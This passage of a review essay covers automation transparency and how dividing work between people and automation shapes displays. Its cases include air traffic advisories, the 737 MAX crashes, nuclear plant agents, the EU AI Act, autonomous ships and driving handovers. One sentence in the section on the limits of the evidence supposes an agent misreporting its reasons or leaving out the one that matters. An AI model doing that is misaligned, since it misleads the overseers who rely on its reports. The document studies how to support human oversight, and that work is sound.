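In *Effects of Transparency on the Acceptance of Automated Resolution Advisories*, Göritzlehner and colleagues (2014) studied how readily people accept an automated system's advice on resolving conflicts. Advice that controllers always reject is useless, but a higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily better, because some of the advice may be wrong.

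In *Ecological Interface Design: Supporting Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice* (Borst et al., 2017), sixteen participants did a task closer to a supervisor's job. They monitored automated advice in a simulation and intervened when they needed or wanted to. The researchers tested a version of the diagram with explicit means-ends links, which help the controller connect what the diagram shows with the aircraft on the radar. In a complex traffic scenario, participants were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing faults with these links.

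The links also seemed to encourage participants to take over from the automation, whether or not it was faulty. Someone who can see every safe option has less reason to accept the one the machine chose. Taking over is harmless if the person's solution is as good and there is time to find it. In heavy traffic, though, controllers could end up doing the work that the automation was supposed to relieve them of. Borst and colleagues suggest seeking a balance between giving people more insight and getting them to follow a single piece of advice. The study had sixteen participants, too few to show where that balance lies.

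According to Linköping University, the MAHALO project (2020–2022) studied transparency and personalised advice for an AI agent that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. It examined whether the agent should solve conflicts as the controller would or make its own way of solving them understandable. For example, a controller who usually sends one aircraft behind the other might receive advice to do that. The controller should be able to check this advice quickly because it matches what they already had in mind. But an agent that copies a person's habits may also copy their mistakes, and the controller loses a second opinion.

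### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS, software hidden from the pilots, pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface at the tail. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022) treat the crashes as evidence about transparency in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*. The official investigations show that poor transparency was an important cause among many.

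Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. They fall into five groups:

| Kind of cause | Findings | Could a better display have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden function | Pilots' manuals and training did not cover MCAS, and an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work | Yes, together with training |
| Design of the function | MCAS relied on a single sensor | It could have revealed the fault but not removed it |
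| Assumptions about pilots | Boeing misjudged how crews would respond | Partly, by making the problem easier to identify |
| Maintenance | A replacement sensor was miscalibrated, and the aircraft's log omitted important details of trouble on the previous flight | Only by warning of the bad sensor |
| Crew performance | The pilots struggled with manual flying, checklists and communication | Partly |

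The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before the crash, and that crew landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. A crew could therefore recover without an explanation of the function, though this is a poor argument for leaving the explanation out.

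The Ethiopian crash shows that knowing about MCAS wasn't enough. By then, Boeing had told airlines about it and reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The crew switched off the electric motor as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and after they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A display that only showed "MCAS active" would not have warned them that the procedure, though correct in principle, depended on the aircraft's speed.

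Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but objected that the report did not adequately address the crew's performance.

Simply adding an extra indicator could even have made things worse. One faulty sensor can set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, as well as alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety tests had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that would cause these other alerts. It recommended design standards for tools that help pilots identify a failure and decide what to deal with first. Such a tool would help a crew with little time by reducing several symptoms to one probable cause.

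Boeing's changes addressed several of these causes. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilots' control column. Boeing also made the sensor disagreement alert standard, and pilots now train for MCAS failures in a simulator. Most of the software changes made MCAS less dangerous rather than more visible. That seems the right priority, since a pilot shouldn't need a good display to survive one bad sensor. Disclosure still matters for any function powerful enough to work against the pilot.

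### Nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation comes closest to making the link between function allocation and displays a formal procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a plant's human factors programme with a guide called NUREG-0711. The applicant identifies the functions needed for safety and allocates them, then analyses the resulting tasks and uses that analysis to design the interface. A reviewer can therefore ask which task an item on the screen supports and which allocation created that task. A second guide, NUREG-0700, gives detailed guidelines for reviewing the interface.

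The technical basis is much older than the guides. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* describes a decision matrix from a 1983 NRC report, which plots each function by how well a person and a machine would perform it:

- If only one of them would perform acceptably, that one gets the function.
- If neither would, the designers should consider redesigning the function.
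- If both would but one is much better, the better one normally gets it.
- If they are close, cost, workers' preferences and experience with proven designs can decide.

The designers treat the result as a hypothesis, test it and revise it until the whole system works.

A function's place on the matrix affects what the display should show, though the matrix itself doesn't cover displays. If the person is nearly as good as the machine, they can check its work by considering the problem themselves, so the display should show the facts of the case. If the machine is far better, the person can't usefully repeat its work and needs an independent check on the result, such as the flows into and out of the tank.

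*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (December 2025) examined whether research since 1983 offers a better basis for the NRC's guidance. The reviewers narrowed 8,729 sources to 123. More than 39% of these described clearly qualitative methods, and nearly 25% described quantitative ones. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer than the qualitative ones.

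The most important gap concerns functions that neither a person nor a computer performs. New reactors may rely on *inherent safety characteristics*, such as a nuclear reaction that slows as the reactor heats up. They may also have *passive safety features*, which engineers build to use natural forces such as gravity. According to the review, existing allocation methods treat people, automation and these features as separate categories, although they work together in an emergency.

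The review illustrates this with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. Automation normally shuts the reactor down, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling it.

The operator does not act on the circulation, so a display based only on the operator's actions might omit it. But the circulation can fail if, for example, a maintenance worker has left a valve closed. The review therefore recommends displays dedicated to active and passive features that start automatically. It calls natural circulation a passive force in one place and an inherent characteristic in another. Unlike a property of the fuel, a flow of water can stop when a valve is closed, so the operator needs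 evidence that the water is moving.

The review also found gaps in the guidance on *adaptive automation*, which changes the division of work during use. It cites an earlier assessment that NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 were adequate for reviewing some aspects, such as monitoring and failure detection, but not what triggers a change or how the operator's role changes with it.

The conclusions probably describe the nuclear literature well, but the reviewers excluded research on driving and did not screen the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 sources. To try to find what they had missed, they checked the reference lists of the papers they included, which added 44 sources.

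The rules for new reactors have changed. A draft of 10 CFR Part 53, published in October 2024, would have required applicants to submit their analysis of safety functions and show how they would allocate those functions among people, automation, passive features and inherent characteristics. The NRC's final version took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). Part 53 is optional, so companies can still apply under the older licensing rules.

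### The law on AI systems and autonomous ships

The EU AI Act requires a usable interface for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret and appropriately use its output. The provider, usually the developer, must also give the deployer instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, limitations and human oversight measures.

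Article 14 covers oversight itself. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
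- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. This is consistent with the view that the domain and the division of work determine the display, but the Act does not prescribe a particular display and leaves the difficult choices to the provider.

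The Act also regulates the division of work for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The interface should probably hide the first person's verdict from the second, who may otherwise just agree with it.

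Under the amended *Article 113*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Annex III duties were originally due in August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes difficulties in applying the Act partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

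The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms that determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A system intended only for convenience or user assistance does not count as one. Articles 13 and 14 largely do not apply to aircraft, marine equipment and cars, because the Act leaves these mainly to sector safety laws.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a non-mandatory international code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

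The code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), is more specific than the AI Act about the division of work. For each mode of operation, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a human or software performs them, who supervises them and from where. The software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, including the status of its tasks. Both the ship and the remote centre should clearly display who has control. The means of overriding autonomous navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

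The code also covers situations where stopping isn't safe. A ship that halts in a busy channel may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. If a ship leaves the conditions for which it was approved, it should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and remote operators. A supervisor needs to know that state in advance, because a failure or a badly timed intervention will probably lead to it.

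Under the code, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the research on supervision. They should also have ample time and sufficient information, which a good display can help to provide. But the operators Bainbridge described lost skill and attention because the automation worked well, so a supervisor could be out of practice even with an interface that meets every requirement in the code.

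| Domain feature | Consequence for the display | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Compress symptoms and reasons, and show what to deal with first | One probable cause in place of several cockpit alerts |
| Many agents or objects per person | Show patterns, and mark the exceptions | A map of where waypoints are densest |
| Costly wrong intervention | Show what will happen if the person steps in | A new heading that leads towards another aircraft |
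| Expert operators | Use their concepts, and leave out what they already know | The effect of GPS settings on a ship's predicted track |
| Established displays | Add agent information to the familiar picture, and make new behaviour obvious | Transparency layers on a ship's radar |
| Physical laws | Draw the limits on what is possible | Forbidden headings and speeds in air traffic control |
| Human intentions | Show what the system assumes others will do, and when this stops fitting | An approaching ship that may not give way |

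## Does transparency help equally when people approve, supervise or only watch?

If the division of work determines what a person needs to see, the same disclosure should help people in some roles more than in others. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues offers a rough check because it groups experiments by what participants had to do. The reviewers searched three databases for research published between 2000 and the start of 2021. From 1,714 records, they selected 17 studies that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Participants responded to an agent's proposals in six studies, supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary in five, and only watched in the other six.

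| Role | Performance | Situation awareness | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering proposals | More correct decisions in three of the four studies that reported them | Only one study, with conflicting measures | No change |
| Supervising | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one study |
| Only watching | Hardly measured | Some gains with a squad robot, otherwise no clear effect | Mostly unchanged |

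The results look best for people who answer proposals, fairly good for supervisors and unclear for people who only watch. But this ranking comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them could also explain it. For example, only the supervision studies included nuclear operators, and only the studies of people watching included the squad robot. About half the studies were military. Twelve used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

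### Approving a proposal

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested an early version of the base-defence agent that proposes two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as a new intelligence report or a change in the commander's intent. Participants had that information, so they could catch the mistake.

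Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates. The last column in the table below is calculated from them, given that five of every eight plans are correct.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plan did barely better than the 63% they would have scored by accepting every plan. Seeing the reasoning too helped participants accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Adding the uncertainty helped them reject more of the wrong plans but made little difference to how often they accepted correct ones. Neither workload nor response time increased.

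This case is about as favourable to transparency as any could be, because the person knew something the agent didn't and the display showed what the agent had taken into account. The person could therefore spot what was missing. When the person and the agent have the same information, there are fewer such gaps to spot.

Other studies of proposals mostly agree. Stowers and colleagues used a later design of the same display and found in 2016 that people accepted correct plans most often when it included uncertainty, but Bhaskara notes that they did not report whether the difference was significant. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for a search by comparing travel time, search time and fuel use. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that greater transparency made these decisions more accurate. Results for speed are less consistent. Of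 the studies that timed people's answers to proposals, one recorded slower responses, two recorded faster ones, and Mercado and colleagues found no difference.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports that a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also found benefits from transparency, large for accuracy and medium for speed, across normal operation and automation failures. Transparency also increased situation awareness and people's dependence on the automation, though more dependence is desirable only when the automation is right.

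Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency usually makes people use automation more accurately but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), this bias has made people less accurate in some studies, while others have found no benefit from transparency.

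If a study reports only how often people accepted good advice, readers can't tell whether those people judged the advice well or just tended to agree. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, acceptance of good plans rose from 76% to 89% as transparency increased, while acceptance of bad plans fell from 45% to 19%, so participants were better at telling them apart. In another experiment, airline pilots acted as ground operators and checked an automated planner's suggestions for where to divert aircraft. They checked the plans less when the planner was more transparent, which may mean that they found what they needed sooner or that they stopped looking.

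The agent's error rate also affects how useful these results are outside the laboratory. Suppose the agent were wrong once in 20 missions instead of three times in eight, and people accepted correct plans and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before. Even with the fullest display, they would make the correct decision only 89% of the time, compared with 95% if they accepted every plan. In practice, people would probably learn that the agent was reliable and reject fewer plans, but they would then also be more likely to accept a wrong one.

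### When extra reasoning made people less careful

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. They also had to answer messages from their commander and look out for threats. Wright measured complacency by counting how often participants accepted wrong recommendations.

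One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it. Wright and colleagues thought that showing the report's age had confused people.

In the first experiment, the map showed events along the convoy's current route but not along the alternative. Seeing the reason for a recommendation made people less complacent. Adding the age of the report largely cancelled this benefit, and according to Bhaskara, people who saw both accepted wrong recommendations about as often as those who saw no reason. The displays did not affect how often people rejected correct recommendations.

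In the second experiment, the map showed events along both routes. Giving the reason now had little effect on complacency, presumably because people could check the recommendation for themselves. But showing the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, and people who saw it decided faster. They more likely gave up on working out what the age meant than struggled with the extra reading, which would have slowed them down. If a report of fog is an hour old, the fog may have cleared or thickened, and the note doesn't help people decide which, so it is easier to defer to the agent.

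People's trust in the agent was a poor indicator of how well they judged its recommendations. In the first experiment, trust scores differed little overall, but they were lowest in the group that saw only the reason, which accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. They were highest in the group that also saw the report's age.

Information about the surroundings mattered, as did information about the agent. People rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations in the second experiment than in the first, whichever display they had. This suggests that a supervisor who can see the situation is more willing to disagree, though it doesn't show that people rejected the right recommendations. People were also more willing to disagree when they used the air traffic display that showed every safe heading.

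An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found a similar reversal in a task where participants had no agent recommendations to approve. Participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints, trying to save battery and fuel. They used less fuel when the display included reasoning than when it showed only basic information. They used more fuel when the display also forecast how each choice would affect the team's resources than when it included the reasoning without the forecast. The forecast was relevant to the task, so relevant information doesn't always help.

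Even information about uncertainty doesn't have a consistent effect. It helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject wrong plans, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), another study of unmanned vehicles, found no benefit from information about the automation's confidence. One possible reason is that Mercado and colleagues' display showed the source of the uncertainty. Someone who reads that fog may affect a vehicle's speed can look for updates on the fog, whereas someone who sees only a low confidence rating knows that something may be wrong but not what to check.

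### Supervising a plant, a drone or a robot

The most realistic evidence on supervision comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operating crews in a full-scope plant simulator.

In the first two, the crews ran the plant with help from automation that controlled individual components. It included controllers that hold a value steady and interlocks that block unsafe actions, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. To make this automation more transparent, Skraaning and Jamieson showed its activity beside the relevant component on the ordinary process displays, provided separate displays for examining controllers and programs in detail, and added spoken messages.

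The crews responded faster to both minor and major disturbances. They also detected more process deviations, completed more of their required tasks, such as start-up steps, and found the work less complex. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages included the cause of a failure. Messages that only identified the failure made no difference.

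In the third experiment, an agent ran whole procedures by itself, including a cold start-up. The crew watched and intervened if the agent was interrupted. The agent displays showed its current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and a history of what it had done. Without these displays, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings.

This agent was very transparent by most definitions, but the crews' situation awareness, workload, goal achievement and self-rated performance did not improve. With the agent displays, they also detected fewer deviations in the process and checked system information less often.

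Experiments with simpler machines give mixed results. In two studies by Chen, Campbell and colleagues, people monitored several drones, steered them around hazards and searched for targets. Showing a drone's past, present and projected path improved situation awareness and lowered workload, and the review also reports faster evasive manoeuvres and more targets found. Messages about what each drone could do for itself had similar benefits. One message, for example, made the division of work explicit by asking the operator to control the drone's altitude and speed and adding that the drone could follow its own flight path.

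Guznov and colleagues asked people to watch a robot follow a track and to return it to the track when it strayed. More transparency increased workload without improving awareness or performance. The increase came mainly from the workload questionnaire's item on physical demand, even though the task was done at a screen. The researchers thought people were reporting the effort of reading more text.

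### Why the agent display did not help the operators

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for automation at the component level, but that designers should not assume it works for agents. The type of agent may explain the difference. A controller that holds a tank at a set level has one goal and a few possible states, whereas an agent that starts up a reactor goes through a long sequence. Knowing the agent's current step doesn't tell the operator whether the plant is responding properly. Such an agent also leaves the crew less involved. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026) cites research on autonomous teammates that again raises the automation conundrum.

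Display placement is another possible explanation. The agent's activities appeared on dedicated displays, while much of the component information was integrated into displays the crews already used. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the dedicated displays may have drawn the operators' attention. But the earlier experiments also included some dedicated displays, and those crews did better, so such displays aren't always harmful. The effect may depend on whether operators consult the display when they have a question or feel they have to keep watching it.

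The third explanation is divided attention. The crews had to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time. Suppose an operator cycles through six process screens, spending 10 seconds on each. Each screen goes unseen for 50 seconds at a time, so a deviation that lasts a minute will always be visible when the operator looks. If the operator also spends 30 seconds per round on the agent's display, each process screen goes unseen for 80 seconds, and the operator will miss such a deviation about one time in five. The operator is looking at screens the whole time in both cases, so a workload questionnaire might not show a change.

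The fall in detection suggests that something drew the crews' attention away from the process, which makes this explanation more convincing than one based on the type of agent alone. Detection should have stayed the same if the displays had only failed to explain a complicated agent. Skraaning and colleagues describe a 2009 simulator experiment, apparently this one, as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

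But the three explanations overlap, and the experiments can't separate them. The crews' job also changed, from running the plant with automatic help to watching an agent run it. A further experiment could keep the agent and the job the same but move the agent's current step onto the process displays, beside the equipment it was operating. If detection recovered, placement would be the likely cause; otherwise, the problem would lie in having to supervise the agent and the plant together, or in the agent itself.

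In all these cases, an agent display should help the operator check the plant, for example by showing the expected reading next to the actual one. A list of completed steps mostly helps the operator check the agent against its own plan, and an agent can complete every step while the plant goes wrong.

### Only watching

In the three squad-robot studies, participants watched a video feed of the simulated robot moving with soldiers and read its display. They also looked for threats or targets in the surroundings, but never had to correct the robot.

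Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) stopped the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about its status, its reasons and what would happen next. Participants knew the robot's status equally well with all four versions of the display. They did best on the questions about reasons and what would happen next when the display included predicted outcomes. When it also included uncertainty, those scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays. Another of the squad-robot studies added the deeper factors behind the robot's choices to the display and found no improvement in awareness. In one of the three studies, participants' eyes rested longer on the display when it had more symbols, which suggests that the extra information took effort to process.

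Two studies put people in self-driving vehicles that they did not have to control. The review's results show no clear pattern for these vehicles or for the other studies in which people only watched. An exception was the effect on workload of an automated wingman that protected the participant's aircraft from missiles. Workload fell when the wingman announced that it would support the participant or correct their errors. This may have little to do with understanding the agent, because people would be relieved to know that the missiles were being dealt with, whatever their role.

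Transparency may still help people who only watch, despite the weak results, because its benefits are hard to measure in this group. If participants make no decisions about the agent, researchers can't measure decision quality. They can measure awareness, but some of any gain may be nearly automatic, as with the ship display. They can also measure how well people spot targets in the surroundings, but the robot's reasons don't help with that task and may distract from it.

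Participants also have little reason to study a display when nothing depends on it. A soldier walking beside a real robot would have to decide whether to follow it, wait for it or keep out of its way. Counting how often the soldier decided correctly would be a better test, although the soldier would then be doing more than watching. Pure watchers may be rare outside the laboratory, and researchers may need to identify the small decisions that people who "only watch" actually make.

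### Changing the job and the display together

Comparisons between studies can't show whether the role itself changes the value of transparency. For that, an experiment has to vary both. Few do.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people rescue victims with a virtual robot in a simple grid world. Each person worked under two arrangements. In one, the human and the robot each had their own four victims to collect. In the other, they shared a list of eight to deliver in order, and the robot needed help with some of them because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. Verhagen and colleagues call this second arrangement high *interdependence*, meaning each party's work depends on the other's.

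They also gave different groups different versions of the robot. A silent one spoke only to ask for necessary help. A "transparent" one reported what it was doing and what it had found. An "explainable" one also gave its reasons, and an adaptive one stopped repeating reasons it had already given and sent fewer messages when time was short. Twice in each task, they paused the simulation and asked participants eight questions about the robot. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

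| Robot | Separate work | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Reports what it does | 42% | 59% |
| Reports what and why | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |

All three talking robots produced significantly better awareness than the silent one when the work was separate, but only the robot that always explained itself did so when the work was shared. This is probably because people who depend on a robot already watch it, so telling them that it is moving to the next room adds little, whereas its reasons are harder to observe.

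However, three of the eight questions were different under shared work, and two of those were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify. The explaining robot stated those limits when it asked for help. The two questions were worth 25 percentage points, so they could account for much of its 15-point advantage over the silent robot. The changed questions also make it unsafe to compare scores directly across the two columns.

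How the robot communicated did not significantly change team performance. Awareness was linked to performance, with each additional percentage point of awareness going with 0.27 points of performance when the work was shared and 0.10 when it was separate. The messages raised awareness most when the work was separate, where this link was weaker. This is only an association, but it is a reason not to judge a display by awareness alone. It also fits the idea that a display should follow the person's tasks, since a person who works separately can do without many of the robot's messages.

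The experiment didn't test oversight, because the robot never made a wrong identification for the human to catch, and in both arrangements it was a teammate rather than something to approve or supervise. The robot was also less capable when the work was shared, which may be why people trusted it less and performed worse.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a wider programme that includes this experiment. Another experiment in the programme gives early evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust a machine when they carry out actions jointly with it. In morally sensitive situations, people preferred being more involved to delegating more to the agent, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. Explanations may therefore affect who feels responsible for a decision as well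 as whether the decision is good.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing approval with supervision. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing fuel. An automated system could take over tasks when it estimated that workload was too high and hand them back when it was low. In half the sessions, the system only suggested these changes and the pilot decided, while in the other half it made them by itself. In half the sessions of each kind, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, and let the pilot adjust how the system decided.

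| Condition | Comprehension (0–1) | Projection (0–1) | Self-rated workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel, pilot decides | 0.85 | 0.36 | 61.8 |
| No panel, system decides | 0.70 | 0.21 | 61.1 |
| Panel, pilot decides | 0.82 | 0.54 | 59.9 |
| Panel, system decides | 0.57 | 0.72 | 62.2 |

Vogl and colleagues combined many measures of workload and concluded that the panel increased it. Overall results were best when pilots decided without the panel and worst when the system decided with it. They recommend hiding such information by default and offering it on demand or in selected phases of flight.

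Their averages only partly support this. They conclude that awareness of what would happen next was better without the panel, but the projection scores in the table are much higher with it. They also conclude that the panel made multitasking less efficient, but the averages for that measure seem to show the opposite. Self-rated workload hardly changed. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the study is weak evidence for hiding information from pilots.

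The comprehension scores are more consistent. Pilots understood the situation better when they made the switch themselves, and the difference was larger with the panel (0.25) than without it (0.15). One question asked which tasks had recently been automated, which is easier to remember for pilots who made the switch themselves. Still, that knowledge is useful, and the panel did not replace it. In this experiment, letting pilots decide improved comprehension more than showing them how the system decided.

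### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the agents in these experiments were simple simulations. The rescue robot followed fixed rules, and the aviators' system used workload scores calculated in advance for 192 combinations of tasks. In Mercado and colleagues' study, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the supporting information on the display was always accurate. A real agent might misreport its reasons or leave out the one that mattered, and a fuller display could then make a bad plan more persuasive. The experiments on proposals provide little evidence about that risk.

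Inexperienced participants are a more familiar weakness. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* argues that studies with experts and more realistic tasks, including both the nuclear experiments and the work with ship navigators, have also generally found that transparency improves performance. This is reassuring about component-level automation. But the experiment in which the operators did worse also used experts and a realistic plant, so expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit.

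Researchers also measure the same thing in different ways. In a study of joint helicopter and drone missions, people with a transparent agent scored higher on tests of situation awareness given while the simulation was paused, but they did not rate their own awareness higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. They could not pool the results of the 17 studies into a single estimate because the studies reported their statistics differently. All 17 added information cumulatively, so the kind and the amount of information changed together. Skraaning and colleagues call the experimental support for the SAT model "fickle" and would like tests of the model to include a baseline control condition.

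Rare errors also make the effect of transparency harder to measure. To detect whether a new display raises the share of wrong proposals that people reject from 60% to 75%, a study would need about 150 wrong proposals with each display, according to a standard calculation that assumes independent decisions, 5% significance and 80% power. An agent that is wrong three times in eight would have to make 400 proposals per display to produce that many errors, and one that is wrong once in 20 would have to make 3,000. This is a good reason to test people with an unreliable agent, but they may then be more alert than they would be with one that rarely fails.

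To test whether the display helps approvers more than supervisors by the same 15 points, the researcher would need about twice as many wrong proposals in each condition. The agent and its errors would also have to be the same in both roles.

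## What must the interface show when the division of work changes during use?

In most of these experiments, participants kept one role throughout a session, but the driver of a modern car may have three roles in half an hour. They may drive through town, supervise the car while it steers along the motorway, and be allowed to look away altogether in a traffic jam.

When designers fix the division of work in advance, the allocation is *static*. In *adaptable* allocation the person changes the division during use, and in *adaptive* allocation the machine does. A driver who switches on cruise control is using adaptable allocation. The European project MEDIATOR set out to build an adaptive system for cars. *HMI Functional Requirements* (van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system would switch control between the driver and the automation, depending on which was fitter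 to drive at that moment.

In many cars, both the driver and the system can change the division of work. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Only a deliberate action by the driver may switch such a system on, but the system can stop assisting by itself when it detects that it is outside its limits.

Operators can learn a fixed division of work in training, but if the division can change during use, the display should show it. Operators need to know who has control now, what they are responsible for, when the division will change, and why.

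Merat and Louw (2020) explain in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* that changing the division of work during use is harder in a car than on a factory floor, because many factory tasks can stop while people sort out who is doing what, but a car on a motorway keeps moving. They also ask whether a system that is working properly should give control to an impaired driver who asks for it. If the system can refuse, the display has to show the refusal and the reason, or the driver may think the button is broken.

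### Three roles in one journey

Here is a hypothetical journey in a car that can drive itself only in slow motorway traffic:

| Stretch | What the car does | The person's role | What the display must make clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Gives warnings | Driver | Assistance is off |
| Open motorway | Steers and controls speed | Supervisor, who watches the road and steps in | The person is still responsible, and whether a limit is coming up |
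| Traffic jam | Does all the driving | Passenger, who may look away but must respond if the car asks | How long this is likely to last |
| Motorway exit | Hands back control | Driver | What to take over, by when and why |

A *takeover* happens when the person regains control of the car. *Mode confusion* happens when the person is mistaken about which mode the system is in and so acts on the wrong division of work.

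The table leaves out what may be the riskiest change in this journey. When the jam clears, the passenger becomes responsible for supervising the car again, but the car goes on steering and braking as before. Merat and Louw contrast this kind of change with one in which the person must also take over steering. Taking over steering demands more of the person, but the change is harder to miss because at some point the car stops steering. When only the responsibility changes, the person may have nothing but the interface to go by.

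How early the interface can announce a change depends on what causes it. At 120 km/h, a car that announces an exit two kilometres ahead gives its driver a minute to put the phone away and look around. When the cause is faded lane markings, the car may be unable to give any notice. Merat and Louw report that despite years of research on takeovers, there is still no widely applicable answer to when the car should present information, in what order and through which sense.

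### When people get the mode wrong

Wilson and colleagues found that drivers supervising an assistance system were sometimes unaware that it had disengaged. Calvi and colleagues found that people tended to drive faster and make risky manoeuvres just after highly automated driving. Liu (2024), who cites both studies in the doctoral thesis *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface*, attributes the second finding to a misconception about the automation's status.

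Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment with "silent" failures, in which the automation stopped working without warning. Each participant drove twice. In one drive, they read words on road signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, drivers left their lane more often after the failure and took longer to regain control. Their gaze was also more erratic, presumably because they were looking for information on both the road and a dashboard display that showed whether the automation was on.

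The experiment mainly shows the effect of distraction, since the extra task was the difference between the drives. But it also shows that an accurate on/off indicator does little for a driver who is looking elsewhere. A warning would have helped, but a car can warn only of failures it detects.

Merat and Louw point out that some manufacturers change a car's capabilities through software updates, so a driver who understood the car before an update may be wrong about it afterwards. The display would then have to show what has changed as well as the current mode.

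### Measuring whether drivers understand

Safety requirements for these interfaces tend to use words such as "clear and unambiguous", which are hard to test. The Dutch infrastructure ministry asked the research institute TNO for a way to do it. Souman, Post and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs*, had 99 people rate six dashboard pictures and used the answers to cut 15 questionnaire items to nine. They then tried the questionnaire on 23 people, who watched one-minute films of three changes of control:

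- from automated to manual driving, because the road was wet;
- from manual to automated driving;
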